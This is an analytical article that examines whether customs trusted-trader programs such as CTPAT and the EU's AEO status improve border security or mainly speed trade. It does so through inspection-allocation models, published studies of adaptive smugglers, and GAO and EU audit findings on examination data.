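# Do Trusted-Trader Programs Improve Security or Mainly Speed Trade? The Evidence

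## What trusted-trader programs do and what would count as a security gain

Trusted-trader programs are voluntary schemes in which a customs authority vets a company's security and its record with customs, then checks its goods less. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs the American program, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), which began in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. The European Union's program grants companies the status of Authorised Economic Operator (AEO), which is also the usual term elsewhere. Governments promise that these programs will make borders safer and trade faster, but the gain in speed is much easier to check.

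The case for trusted-trader programs is that the companies that load, seal and carry goods are better placed than customs officers to prevent tampering. A container passes from a factory to a truck, a warehouse, a port and a ship before customs in the destination country sees it, and at each handover somebody can slip something in. Officers cannot open every container, and opening one on arrival is too late if it holds a bomb. The companies need a reason to pay for better security, so customs offers them shorter waits.

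### The bargain in CTPAT

*Asset-Based and Non-Asset-Based Third Party Logistics Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT)* (2025), a U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) notice opening a trial for logistics firms, describes how a company joins. The applicant fills in an online profile with its addresses and contacts, then a longer security profile explaining how it meets CBP's minimum criteria for its type of business. A CBP supply chain security specialist reads both, raises any gaps with the company, and approves or refuses the application. An approved company is "certified" and starts receiving benefits before anyone from CBP has visited. Within about a year, the specialist visits the company's premises to check that the security measures it described are in place, a step called validation. CBP must repeat validation at least every four years, and auditors have found weaknesses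 in how it does so.

*Supply Chain Security* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives examples of the wide-ranging membership criteria. Members must control who handles the high-security seals on containers, put barriers around cargo yards, screen employees, vet their business partners and test their computer networks. Sea carriers on high-risk routes need outside audits of their security at least five times a year. Many of the requirements are for written procedures. A specialist can confirm on a visit that a procedure exists and that the fence is up, but it is harder to tell whether a bribed loader would get round them.

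What the company gets in return runs mainly through the Automated Targeting System, software that applies a set of rules to every arriving shipment and gives it a risk score. High scores draw inspections. Congress fixed three tiers of membership in 2006, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, and tied each to that score:

- Tier 1 is for certified companies. CBP may lower their scores by no more than 20 percent of the threshold that marks a shipment as high-risk.
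- Tier 2 is for validated companies. They can get reduced scores, fewer examinations, and priority when CBP does search their cargo. Congress set no cap on the score reduction here.
- Tier 3 is for companies whose security exceeds the criteria. Their scores and examinations can fall further, and CBP can release their cargo faster at every threat level, so the advantage can last through an alert.

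If the high-risk threshold were 100 points, a Tier 1 company could get at most 20 points off a shipment's score. A shipment that would have scored 115 could drop to 95, below the threshold, while one that would have scored 130 would stay above it. According to GAO, a lower score generally makes an examination less likely, but officers may examine any shipment for any reason they think necessary. Other benefits include faster lanes at land crossings and seaports, and easier passage abroad under 19 arrangements in which CBP and a foreign customs service accept each other's validations.

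The program has a small staff for its size. It had almost 11,000 members in August 2025. Importers made up 30 percent, and most of the rest were trucking firms, foreign manufacturers, customs brokers and freight consolidators. Members accounted for over 51 percent of US imports by value in fiscal 2023, though their share of containers may differ. CBP ran the program with 157 people and $40.5 million a year, a budget that did not change between fiscal 2020 and 2025. There were about 70 members for each employee, and roughly $3,700 a year for each member to cover applications, visits, revalidations and the investigation of anything that went wrong.

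The EU offers two types of trusted status, and a company can hold both. According to the European Commission's *Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) programme*, applicants for either need a clean record on customs, tax and business crime, proper books and sound finances. The customs type also requires professional competence and makes simplified procedures easier to obtain. Only the security type requires security and safety measures, so a statistic about "AEOs" can include companies that never had to show any. The Commission promises members fewer physical and documentary checks, advance notice when customs selects a shipment, priority treatment and the chance to request a location for the check. Holders of the security type also gain recognition in partner countries. AEOs handle more than 80 percent of the EU's exports and about three-quarters of its imports, according to The Irish Times'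 *Trusted traders scheme need more clarity, European auditors warn* (2023). The European Union's *Regulation* (2026) of September 16 replaced the customs code, the law underlying the program, but kept AEO status. Crowell & Moring's *EU Co-Legislators Agree on UCC Proposal* (2026), a law firm's summary of the reform, describes a more advanced tier, the "Trust and Check" trader, who gives customs comprehensive data on its goods and can release them into the EU market without active customs intervention.

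### Two purposes in one law

In the U.S. Code, Congress authorized CTPAT to strengthen the security of the supply chain and the border and "to facilitate the movement of secure cargo", both by giving benefits to companies that meet the requirements. Faster trade is therefore an aim of the program and also what CBP offers companies in return for better security. The program would fail half its mandate if it only sped up trade, or if it secured cargo by delaying everyone. The questions are how much it improves security and speeds up trade, and whether the added security justifies the checks CBP gives up.

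U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Accountability and transparency features in the United States' Customs Trade Partnership* (2024) lists the three measures that the program reports every quarter: 98 percent of members comply with the security criteria, importers saved $46 million in fiscal 2023 through fewer examinations, and the agency's trade partnership programs cover 51.2 percent of imports by value. The savings alone slightly exceed the program's budget, but they don't account for what members spend to meet the criteria. None of these measures counts smuggling. The compliance rate comes closest, but it measures the precautions companies take, such as locks, training and paperwork, rather than what crosses the border. In 2024 Congress ordered GAO to assess the program's effectiveness, including whether security incidents involved members or other companies.

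The most sensible standard for a security gain is that less illicit cargo gets through the border as a whole than would if the same officers worked without the program. The measure has to cover the whole border because other companies' cargo could cancel out an improvement among members. Most of the difficulty in this subject arises because nobody can observe what would have happened without the program.

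### The measurements, in one small port

The terms are easier to distinguish using a hypothetical port that receives 10,000 shipments a year, half from members of a trusted-trader program and half from nonmembers.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Examinations | 100 | 500 |
| Examination rate | 2% | 10% |
| Violations found | 1 | 10 |
| Hit rate | 1% | 2% |
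| Illicit shipments, if the hit rate equals prevalence | 50 | 100 |
| Illicit shipments that get through | 49 | 90 |

The examination rate is the share of shipments that customs selects for inspection. The hit rate is the share of examined shipments in which officers find a violation. Prevalence is the share of all shipments that carry something illicit, detected or not. A security program is meant to lower prevalence, but this is the only one of the three measures that customs services cannot calculate from their records.

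Officers at this port made ten seizures from non-members and one from members, but most of that gap exists because they examined five times as many non-member shipments. The hit rate for non-members was only twice as high, so the seizure counts don't show that their shipments are ten times as likely to carry contraband. A hit rate equals prevalence only if officers choose shipments at random and never miss anything. In practice they choose shipments that look suspicious, which pushes the hit rate above prevalence, perhaps by different amounts in the two groups. The counts are also small, and one find in 100 examinations is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1 percent to about 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

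The same caution applies to the outcome that CBP does record, the security incident. This broad category covers the entry of prohibited or otherwise harmful goods or people into the supply chain. GAO's examples include a truck carrying marijuana, a ship carrying goods that infringe trademarks and an aircraft carrying khat, a plant-based stimulant. An incident is counted only if someone discovers it, so a group that officers examine less will tend to show fewer incidents even if it smuggles just as much.

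Two further terms concern what caused a difference. A selection effect is a difference between members and non-members that existed before the members joined and that the program did not cause. If the port's members already had a prevalence of 1 percent in the year before they applied, the whole gap is selection, and their new fences and seals have had no measurable effect so far. Selection is almost certain in CTPAT because of its entry rules. The statute requires applicants to show a history of moving cargo, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection describes the program as open to companies with no significant past security-related events.

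Displacement is the movement of smuggling from one route or type of company to another in response to checks. Suppose members tighten their security and their illicit shipments fall from 50 to 20, but smugglers book the other 30 with non-members, whose total rises from 100 to 130. The members' figures improve, but the port still receives 150 illicit shipments. Smuggling can also shift toward members, because their goods face fewer checks.

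### Three ways to a gain

A trusted-trader program might reduce what gets through in three different ways, each of which needs its own evidence. Advocates tend to treat them as one. In its notice, CBP argues within a few lines that members put security measures in place, that they are therefore low-risk, and that the agency can turn its attention to cargo of unknown risk.

**Hardening.** Members may become more secure because they joined. They might buy better seals, screen their drivers, and drop careless suppliers, leaving smugglers fewer openings. Evidence for this would be a fall in prevalence at the same companies after they joined, compared with similar companies that did not join over the same years, ideally measured by random examinations. The evidence would be stronger if the fall came soon after companies met the criteria, in one cohort after another.

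In a 2010 survey that U.S. Customs and Border Protection cites, only about 52 percent of member businesses said they had a formal system for managing supply chain risk before they joined, which left room for improvement. Of the businesses that had one, 87.6 percent agreed at least somewhat that membership had strengthened their ability to manage that risk. This makes hardening plausible, but these are members' opinions of themselves, and a company can sincerely believe it manages risk better while its containers carry as much cocaine as before.

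**Sorting.** Vetting may help customs identify safe companies even if it doesn't make any company safer. This selection effect is a benefit here, though it is the main difficulty in showing that a program hardens companies' security. Evidence for sorting would need to show that members had a lower prevalence of contraband than other companies before they joined. It would also need to show that vetting added something to customs' targeting software, which may already rate those companies as low risk. A company with twenty years of clean imports looks safe without a certificate, so vetting is worthwhile only if it predicts contraband better than the records customs already holds. One good test would take applicants with similar histories and compare those CBP accepted with those it refused. If random examinations later found more contraband among the refused applicants, the specialists were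 learning something from the files and visits.

Sorting is also not enough by itself, because identifying an honest company does not stop anyone else's shipment. It improves security only if customs acts on the information.

A trusted-trader program can improve security by freeing inspectors' time, if customs examines members less and spends the hours elsewhere. Evidence of this would be that examinations of non-members increased or became more thorough as examinations of members fell, and that the extra work found violations officers would otherwise have missed. The $46 million that importers saved is not evidence of this, because it measures companies' savings rather than inspectors' hours. If customs used the hours to shorten queues or lost them to a staffing cut, the program sped up trade without improving security in this way.

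Hardening could reduce smuggling even if customs examined members as often as before. The other two depend on customs examining some cargo less so that it can examine the rest more. If the vetting is poor, lighter checks go to companies that do not deserve them, and the border ends up less secure than it was without a program. Even with good vetting, whether moving examinations from members to non-members lowers smuggling overall depends on how smugglers respond.

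## Models of inspection: when lighter checks on vetted traders help or hurt

Moving examinations from members to non-members can raise or lower the amount of contraband that customs catches, depending on conditions that a simple example can show. In this example, a customs service receives 1,000,000 containers a year, half of them from members, and has the staff to examine 50,000. Contraband is hidden in 50 of the members' containers and 250 of the non-members'. Officers choose containers at random within each group, and an examination always finds any contraband inside.

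| Situation | Members examined | Others examined | Contraband with members | Contraband with others | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for everyone | 5% | 5% | 50 | 250 | 15 |
| Lighter checks on members | 2% | 8% | 50 | 250 | 21 |
| 100 smugglers switch to members | 2% | 8% | 150 | 150 | 15 |
| All smugglers switch to members | 2% | 8% | 300 | 0 | 6 |

If officers treat all traders equally, they open 5 percent of all containers and catch 5 percent of the contraband, or 15 containers. Cutting the members' rate to 2 percent saves 15,000 examinations, enough to raise everyone else's rate to 8 percent. Officers then catch one of the members' 50 contraband containers and 20 of the other 250, for a total of 21, which is 40 percent more with the same staff.

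Smugglers then notice the lighter checks and start moving their goods into members' containers. Once 100 of them have done so, the catch falls back to 15, the same as before the program. If they all did, customs would catch only 6.

### The break-even rule

Let *m* be members' share of all containers, *s* their share of the contraband, and *C* the number of contraband containers. Customs starts with one examination rate for everyone and cuts the members' rate by *d*.

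1. The cut loses *C* × *s* × *d* catches among members.
2. Spreading the freed examinations over the remaining containers raises their rate by *d* × *m* / (1 − *m*).
3. The higher rate adds *C* × (1 − *s*) × *d* × *m* / (1 − *m*) catches among non-members.

Subtracting the loss from the gain leaves:

change in catch = *C* × *d* × (*m* − *s*) / (1 − *m*)

In the example this is 300 × 0.03 × (1/2 − 1/6) / (1/2), which is 6. The sign depends only on *m* − *s*, so lighter checks on members raise the catch only while members' share of the contraband is below their share of the traffic. A deeper cut in checks only makes the gain or loss bigger.

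This condition is fairly easy to meet, since members need only be cleaner than the average company. But their share of traffic has to be measured in containers. CTPAT's members bring in about half of US imports by value, but *Securing the Containerized Supply Chain* (Bakshi and Gans, 2010) puts them at about 30 percent of container traffic in the late 2000s. At that share, lighter checks would start to backfire once members carried 30 percent of the contraband.

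The formula should not be applied mechanically. If smugglers never switched to members' containers, the best policy would be to stop examining members and open 10 percent of the other containers, which would catch 25. But that policy would give smugglers a route with no risk of examination.

### What changes when an assumption fails

**The example assumes that customs reuses every freed examination.** If it reuses none, the catch falls from 15 to 13.5, because officers examine fewer members and no more non-members. To break even, customs must use at least a fifth of the 15,000 freed examinations on non-members. A program that uses most of the savings to shorten queues can still catch slightly more than before, but only if members are as clean as the example assumes.

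In practice, officers open the most suspicious containers first, rather than choosing at random within each group as a simple model would assume. The effect of shifting examinations from members to non-members therefore depends less on each group's average smuggling rate than on which containers are affected. Customs stops opening the least suspicious member containers it used to examine, and starts opening the most suspicious non-member containers it used to leave shut. If customs already finds nearly all the detectable smuggling among non-members with its targeting software, the extra examinations may turn up very little, even though non-members smuggle more on average.

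The rule assumes that examinations work equally well on both groups. If officers miss half the contraband in every container they open, catches fall by half in both groups and the rule still holds. The break-even point changes if officers miss a larger share in one group than in the other.

**The rule assumes that the amount of contraband is fixed.** Suppose better security at member companies cuts their contraband containers from 50 to 20 and no smugglers switch to another route. Inspectors then catch about 20 containers instead of 21, but the number getting through falls from 279 to about 250. Because the catch can fall even when the border becomes safer, the rule is useful only for deciding how to allocate examinations, not for evaluating a program that also improves its members' security.

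Models that maximize the average number of contraband containers caught treat all contraband as equally harmful. This makes sense for cigarettes or counterfeit shoes, but not for weapons, because the harm from one missed weapon can outweigh everything else.

The assumption that smugglers stay put is the one that most of the published models drop.

### Attackers who learn who gets lighter checks

*Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) studied the system that US airports then used to choose passengers for a thorough search. Software gave each passenger a secret risk score, but passengers could tell whether officers had singled them out. An organized group could therefore learn over time which of its members the software rated low-risk.

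Chakrabarti and Strauss compared two ways of choosing 8 percent of passengers for a thorough search. One picks all of them at random, and the other picks 6 percent by risk score and 2 percent at random. They assumed that a thorough search catches an attacker 75 percent of the time and an ordinary one 25 percent, figures they admit are arbitrary. The random system then catches 0.08 × 75 + 0.92 × 25 = 29 percent of attackers. If attackers send only people whom the software never picks, the risk-based system catches 0.02 × 75 + 0.98 × 25 = 26 percent. Chakrabarti and Strauss report a gap of four points, but their figures give three. In their simulations, the advantage of risk scoring vanished quickly once attackers could learn, even when the scores were quite accurate.

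The paper's abstract concludes that profiling is less secure than random search, a stronger claim than its mathematics supports. Risk scoring still performs better if it flags attackers more than 6 percent of the time, so the result depends on a group always having somebody the software overlooks. The importance of the ordinary search is a more robust result. Ordinary searches account for 23 of the random system's 29 percentage points, and raising their success rate from 25 to 40 percent lifts the total to almost 43 percent. That 14-point gain is far larger than the three-point difference between the two systems once attackers know whom the software overlooks.

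Trusted-trader programs make it easier to learn which companies get lighter checks, because membership is often public. Anyone can look up a company's AEO status on the European Commission's website. But anyone who wants to exploit the lighter checks still has to get goods into those companies' containers, and the programs rely on that being difficult.

Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011), three RAND researchers, modeled that difficulty in *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*. In their scheme, air passengers apply for trusted status, pass a background check and then get less screening, and all the saved effort goes to screening everyone else. They assumed that the chance of detecting an attacker is 1 − e^(−r), where *r* is the effort spent on each person, so each additional unit of effort improves detection by less. If normal screening catches 80 percent of attackers,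 doubling the effort raises the detection rate to 96 percent, and halving the effort lowers it to 55 percent.

In their middle case, 100 attackers a year try to pass, and 20 succeed without the program. The background check rejects 70 percent of attackers who apply and 20 percent of innocent applicants. Rejected attackers join the ordinary line. The table shows how many attackers get through when the authorities choose the best cut in screening.

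| Public applying | No attackers apply | 25% apply | 50% apply | All apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 25% | 14.8 | 18.5 | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| 50% | 8.9 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 19.6 |

The break-even rule accounts for this pattern. If half the public applies, 40 percent of travelers end up trusted. If every attacker applies, 30 percent of attackers end up trusted too. Because that share is lower than the share of travelers, the program can still help a little. If only a quarter of the public applies, 20 percent of travelers are trusted, which is below the attackers' 30 percent, so no cut in screening helps.

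With diminishing returns, the cut can be too deep, which is not true in the container example. In the bottom-right cell, the formula gives a best cut of about 16 percent, which lets 19.6 attackers through. A 75 percent cut would let through about 26, more than with no program. With better vetting that rejects 90 percent of attackers and 10 percent of innocent applicants, the figure in that cell falls from 19.6 to 13.3.

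Jackson and colleagues also considered honest members whom attackers trick or coerce, and members who turn bad after vetting. A better background check at entry helps with neither. To guard against trickery and coercion, they kept screening of trusted travelers at no less than a quarter of the normal level, a minimum they call arbitrary. To catch members who turn bad, they suggested repeating the background check more often, at a cost. Cargo programs can apply both remedies by setting a minimum rate of random examinations for members and revalidating them frequently.

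Jackson and colleagues disagree with Chakrabarti and Strauss because they make different assumptions about what share of attackers reach the lightly checked group. *Carnival Booth* in effect assumes that all of them do, in which case lighter checks must reduce security. Jackson and colleagues let the share vary and found many cases in which a program helps.

### How strongly to concentrate checks

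Even if customs knew every company's true risk, examining companies in proportion to that risk would be a mistake under some conditions. *Strong profiling not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) models a population with one guilty person, in which each individual has a known probability *p* of being guilty. A checkpoint repeatedly picks people to check, each with some probability *q*, without tracking whom it has already cleared. The expected number of checks needed to find the guilty person is the sum of *p*/*q* over everyone.

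If officers ignore risk, every *q* is 1/*N* and the sum is *N*. If they check people in exact proportion to risk, *q* equals *p*, every term is 1, and the sum is again *N*. Profiling this way gains nothing because officers repeatedly check the same high-risk but innocent people. The sum is smallest when *q* is proportional to the square root of *p*, so somebody nine times as risky should face three times as many checks.

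Suppose the smuggler is a regular shipper, half of all shippers are members, and each non-member is five times as likely to be the smuggler as each member. Checking non-members five times as often as members takes as many checks on average as checking at random. Checking them about 2.2 times as often finds the smuggler with 13 percent fewer checks on average. Press showed that shippers whose guilt is harder to spot should get more checks than their risk alone would suggest. This could apply to members if a smuggler with inside help can hide goods better.

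Press's square-root formula gives reason to doubt that a company with a fifth of the risk should automatically get a fifth of the checks, but customs can't simply use it to set examination rates. Customs keeps records, so a service can avoid much of the waste by checking a company less often after several clean examinations. The formula also minimizes the time to find one culprit, whereas the container example maximizes the yearly catch.

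### Paying companies to improve their security

The models so far treat the vetted group's risk as fixed, but Bakshi and Gans modeled CTPAT as a way to change it. In their game, CBP first sets its policy for inspections and for audits of members. Companies then decide whether to join, weighing the cost of compliance against fewer delays. Finally, terrorists who can attempt one attack choose the container with the best prospects.

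In this model, CBP's best policy is usually not to inspect containers below some risk score and to inspect those above it with a probability that rises with the score, so that every container above the threshold offers an attacker the same expected payoff. If one offered a higher payoff, attackers would pick it, and CBP would be wasting effort on the others. Inspections depend only on the score, so members get fewer of them only because their security measures have lowered their scores. CTPAT, by contrast, lowers a company's score for being a member. If that reduction is larger than the real fall in risk, members' containers become the attackers' best option.

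Members also have a reason to cheat, since they can get the shorter waits without spending on security. Bakshi and Gans found that CBP cannot prevent this without audits or something similar. If the penalty for cheating is *k* times the benefit of membership, CBP should audit a fraction 1/(1 + *k*) of members each year. If the penalty equals the benefit, CBP should audit half of them. CBP must revalidate members at least every four years, and if that amounts to a 25 percent chance in any year, the formula requires a penalty three times the benefit. Bakshi and Gans acknowledge that their rate may be too high, because they counted reduced inspection as the only benefit of joining.

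In Bakshi and Gans's model, the program lowers the expected loss from an attack and leaves companies no worse off when inspection capacity is fixed. But they assumed that members' containers are less risky, so the result is not evidence that CTPAT works. They show that both CBP and the companies can benefit if the security measures lower risk and CBP audits properly.

Two of their findings make it harder to judge a program by its size. CBP may gain by inspecting some high-risk containers more than security requires, because longer delays push companies to join. Under some further assumptions, more inspection capacity leads to fewer members, because CBP needs their help less. Growing membership could therefore accompany either better security or a shortage of inspectors.

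In a newer model, from *Securing Containerized Supply Chain through Public and Private Partnership* (Nikoofal, Pourakbar and Gümüş, 2022), the attacker can respond more fully to the program. The attacker sees which companies are members and how much each has invested in security, then chooses a target and how much effort to put into the attack. The inspection rate needed to deter an attack on a company rises with its traffic, its riskiness and the damage an attack would do, and falls as its security improves.

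A company's attractiveness, *A*, is the product of traffic, riskiness and damage, and *z* is its level of security. If inspectors miss a fraction *g* of what they look for, the lowest inspection rate that deters is (*A* − *z*) / ((1 − *g*) × *A*). When *g* is 10 percent and security is 40 percent of *A*, customs must inspect 67 percent of the company's containers. If joining the program raises security to 70 percent of *A*, inspecting 33 percent is enough. If security reaches 100 percent of *A*, customs doesn't need to inspect any. If security is below 10 percent of *A*, even inspecting every container fails to deter.

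This is the best theoretical case for an inspection-free lane, but it requires members to be so secure that an attack would not be worthwhile even without inspections. The model also assumes that spending money on compliance improves security. Nikoofal and colleagues also found that when customs lacks the capacity to inspect every company at a deterrent rate, inspection alone never deters the adversary, who moves to a company that customs inspects too little. Improving security at some companies likewise pushes the threat toward the most attractive target outside the program. They also describe a 2017 model by Bagchi and Paul, in which the government divides its money between inspection and intelligence work and spends less on intelligence than would minimize congestion.

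### Certification as one layer among several

*Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers* (Wein, Wilkins and colleagues, 2006) models CTPAT certification as the first of eleven layers of defense against nuclear smuggling. Container seals and targeting software come next, followed by radiation tests, imaging and manual searches at the foreign and US ports. In the model, the government designs the system to maximize the chance of detection, given that an adversary will then look for the route where detection is least likely.

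They gave certification a 20 percent chance of stopping an attempt to use a certified company's container. They said the program then ran essentially on an honor system. They described their values for the early layers as "chosen somewhat arbitrarily", though they tried to err on the high side. They also assumed the targeting software would never flag a weapon in a certified company's container, and would flag a weapon in an uncertified company's container only 5 percent of the time.

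Given these numbers, testing only the containers the software flags cannot provide much protection, however good the tests are. Stronger certification would not fix this, because an adversary could use an uncertified company instead. Wein and colleagues concluded that better security required radiation tests and imaging for "trusted" containers too. By "trusted" they meant the roughly 97 percent that the software did not flag, whether or not a program member had shipped them. For this kind of threat, trusted status could reasonably excuse a company from a slow manual search, but not from a test quick enough to run on every container.

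### The numbers that the models had to assume

Each model depends on quantities that its authors could not look up.

| Quantity | What the models assume |
|---|---|
| Members' risk compared with non-members' | Lower (Bakshi and Gans) |
| Effect of compliance spending on security | Security rises in proportion (Nikoofal and colleagues) |
| Chance that vetting rejects an attacker | 50, 70 or 90 percent (Jackson and colleagues) |
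| Chance that certification stops an infiltration | 20 percent (Wein and colleagues) |
| Chance that ordinary screening catches an attacker | 25 percent (Chakrabarti and Strauss); 40 to 95 percent (Jackson and colleagues) |
| Share of attackers who seek trusted status | Anything from none to all (Jackson and colleagues) |
| Share of saved effort that goes to other checks | All of it (Jackson and colleagues) |

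Customs could work out the last of these, and members' share of containers, from its own staffing and examination records. Covert tests could measure how often examinations miss something. The share of attackers who would try to exploit a program is much harder to estimate, and Jackson and colleagues doubted that intelligence work would ever produce a precise figure.

The break-even rule depends on members' share of contraband. Customs could in principle measure this share through random examinations, but contraband is so rare that they would find very little. In the container example, 10,000 random examinations of members' containers a year would find one violation on average. Even the improvement in the total catch, from an average of 15 a year to 21, would be hard to detect, because each yearly count varies by about four or five through luck alone. Customs would need roughly four years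 of data under each policy to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence, provided that smugglers did not change their behavior in the meantime.

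## Inspection rates of members and non-members

CBP has published several figures for how much less often it examines members' cargo than non-members', ranging from 3.4 to 9 times less. In 2017, GAO found that CBP's data were too unreliable to show whether members were getting lighter checks. Accurate figures would show whether CBP gave members the lighter checks it promised, but they would not be enough on their own to draw conclusions about smuggling.

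### The official ratios

CBP's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Minimum Security Criteria for Importers* (March 2005) stated that members were six times less likely than other companies to undergo a security examination and four times less likely to undergo a trade examination, which checks compliance with import rules. CBP also tracked a single yearly ratio for importers, with a target of 3.5, and GAO published three years of results in a 2008 audit. In its 2017 audit, GAO quoted two later claims, one from a January 2014 guide to the program's benefits and one from CBP's budget request for fiscal 2016.

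| Date | Members compared with non-members | Type of examination | Times less likely | Members' rate as a share of non-members' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2005 | Importers | Security | 6 | 17% |
| March 2005 | Importers | Trade | 4 | 25% |
| Fiscal 2005 | Importers | Not specified | 4.1 | 24% |
| Fiscal 2006 | Importers | Not specified | 3.4 | 29% |
| Fiscal 2007 | Importers | Not specified | 3.5 | 29% |
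| January 2014 | Tier 2 | Security | About 3.5 | 29% |
| January 2014 | Tier 3 | Security | 9 | 11% |
| Fiscal 2016 budget | Importers | Security or compliance | 4 to 6 | 17–25% |

These figures cover different companies and different kinds of examination, so they do not form a trend. Some that appear to conflict may be consistent. For example, the 2005 ratios of 6 and 4 would combine to 4.1 if about 7 percent of non-members' examinations were for security and the rest were for trade. The fiscal 2016 claim is harder to explain because it uses the same 4 and 6 that CBP gave in 2005, although the yearly ratio had dropped to about 3.5 in between. CBP may have measured the same values again or reused the old ones.

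A ratio also doesn't show how rare examinations are. FreightWaves' *CBP postpones benefits for C-TPAT qualifiers* reports that in the program's early years, CBP pulled aside one in 306 shipments from certified members (0.3 percent) for a secondary inspection, compared with one in 47 from other companies (2.1 percent). An importer with 50 shipments a year could expect roughly one inspection a year outside the program and one every six years inside it. But about a third of such importers would go a whole year without an inspection even outside the program, so a small member would struggle to notice the difference.

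FreightWaves reported that many companies complained of no tangible drop in examinations, while CBP's commissioner, Robert Bonner, repeated the six-times figure. Both could have been right, because other agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration, also inspect arriving cargo by their own criteria, and companies may have been counting those inspections too.

### GAO's test of the data

For its 2017 audit, GAO tried to check the benefits of membership against CBP's own records. It used fiscal 2011 to 2015 data from the Dashboard, a reporting tool CBP built in 2012 that draws on several of the agency's databases to produce rates for members and non-members. GAO compared the two groups' examination rates in each year for air, truck, vessel and rail, making 20 comparisons. It counted both physical inspections and X-ray or gamma-ray scans as examinations. It also compared how often CBP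 put shipments on hold and how long it took to release them.

Members did not consistently have lower examination rates, lower hold rates or shorter processing times than non-members. Tier 2 members, whose security CBP had validated, also did not consistently do better than Tier 1 members, which CBP had only certified. The program's director and staff told GAO that the results surprised them. When they looked further, they found apparent errors in the data or the formulas, including in the number of examinations on the southwest border in 2015. They had not worked out the full cause when GAO published its audit.

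The errors probably lasted because few people depended on the Dashboard. Only the program's managers used it, the program office did not regularly review its data, and staff had never finished testing it because other work took priority. GAO did not publish any of the rates, but it concluded that CBP had likely relied on questionable data since 2012 and could not be sure that members had consistently received the benefits it advertised.

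The Dashboard's data are too unreliable to show whether members benefited. Its errors undermine the claims in the 2014 guide and the fiscal 2016 budget, but not the ratios for fiscal 2005 to 2007, which are older than the tool. CBP published those claims while data from the tool contradicted them, and it started looking for errors only after GAO showed it the results.

CBP took two years to satisfy the auditors. According to GAO's record, CBP supplied preliminary examination rates by tier and mode of transport in July 2017, then had trouble importing data from an older system. During 2018 it sent GAO an analysis of the causes, an action plan and a list of members whose status in the system was wrong. A government shutdown delayed the corrections, and in March 2019 CBP documented that its staff had made them. GAO then closed the recommendation. Its record describes the corrected accounts but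 does not include a new comparison of members and non-members.

Wrong membership records could explain part of the missing advantage. Suppose CBP examines 2 percent of members' shipments and 8 percent of non-members', or four times the rate. If a quarter of the shipments recorded in each group really belong to the other, the recorded rates become 3.5 and 6.5 percent, and the non-members' rate is less than twice the members'. Random mislabeling on this scale shrinks the gap but cannot eliminate it, so where members' recorded rate was no lower than non-members', something else must have contributed, such as a faulty formula or a real failure to deliver the benefit.

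Differences in the routes members and non-members use could also hide a real benefit. Suppose officers examine 20 percent of non-members' trucks at a southern crossing and 4 percent at a northern one, and halve both rates for members. If 80 percent of members' trucks use the southern crossing but only 20 percent of non-members' do, the overall examination rate is 8.4 percent for members and 7.2 percent for non-members, even though officers examine members' trucks half as often at each crossing. If members mostly used the northern crossing instead, the overall rates would exaggerate their advantage. GAO compared trucks with trucks and ships with ships, which removes only some of this problem. A fair comparison would also match shipments by crossing, type of goods and the company's record with customs.

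### Savings in place of rates

CBP now promotes the money that members save through fewer examinations. CT Strategies' *CTPAT 2024 Impact Report*, a consultancy's summary of the program's own report, puts these savings at over $47 million in fiscal 2024, slightly more than the year before. Veroot's *CTPAT ROI*, a blog post by a compliance vendor, states that CBP withholds the examination rates for members and non-members on national security grounds. This is partly reasonable, since smugglers could use the rates to choose a route, but CBP advertised the ratio between the two rates for more than a decade.

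The savings figure depends on an estimate of how often CBP would have examined the same companies if they had not joined. CBP began collecting data for such a measure in fiscal 2016, and officials told GAO the following year that they needed to recheck the data before using the measure.

Veroot estimates that a typical examination costs an importer $1,500 to $3,000, including the delay. At that cost, $47 million in savings would equal roughly 16,000 to 31,000 avoided examinations, out of more than 38 million shipments that enter the United States each year. FreightWaves' older rates, 0.3 percent for members and 2.1 percent for non-members, would mean about 170,000 avoided examinations even if members sent only a quarter of those shipments. Either the gap has narrowed a great deal or CBP assumes a much lower cost per examination, which is plausible if most are quick scans. CBP could settle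 the question by publishing the number of avoided examinations behind the savings.

### Lighter checks in the EU

The main EU evidence is a survey of AEOs that the European Court of Auditors (2023), the EU's external auditor, conducted in September and October 2022. Only 60 percent of respondents said they had noticed fewer physical and documentary checks because of their AEO status.

The auditors received 3,259 replies, from about 18 percent of the more than 18,000 AEOs. They had asked national customs services to email the questionnaire to every AEO, but some only advertised it on their websites. The companies that replied may therefore differ from the rest, though it is hard to guess how. Satisfied companies might have been more willing to help, or companies with a grievance might have been keener to report it.

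The 60 percent figure is based on respondents' answers, not on examination records. Like the small American importer, an AEO with few shipments could receive lighter checks for years without noticing. Other respondents may have received no reduction at all. The auditors visited five countries and found that one halved physical and documentary checks for AEOs, while another did not always consider AEO status when choosing whom to check. One country gave lighter checks only to the company receiving the goods, so an AEO acting as a customs broker would get no reduction there.

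Which checks are reduced also depends on the type of status. Under EU guidelines published by Spain's tax agency, the Agencia Tributaria, holders of the security type should get fewer security and safety checks, and holders of the customs type should get fewer checks of other kinds. In both cases, customs services are supposed to do this by lowering the company's risk rating, but the size of the reduction may vary. A respondent with only the customs type could therefore report fewer checks even if its security checks had not changed.

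The European Commission found similar differences when it visited all member countries between 2019 and 2022. In its reply to the auditors, *The Authorised Economic Operators* (2023), it said that some countries granted the benefits as the law provides, while in others the situation was "less clear". The Commission also pointed out that the law lets customs withhold the benefits from goods it has identified as a risk.

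The Commission collects one statistic that could allow a real comparison, the percentage of customs checks carried out on AEOs. If AEOs sent 75 percent of shipments and received half of the checks, their examination rate would be a third of other companies'. But countries supply these data voluntarily. The European Court of Auditors found that between 9 and 26 countries reported on each AEO indicator, and that no indicator had data from every country.

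### What a lower examination rate establishes

Companies receive lighter checks as a reward for joining, so a lower examination rate shows that customs delivered the reward. The rate would fall as soon as CBP lowered members' risk scores, even if no member had improved its security.

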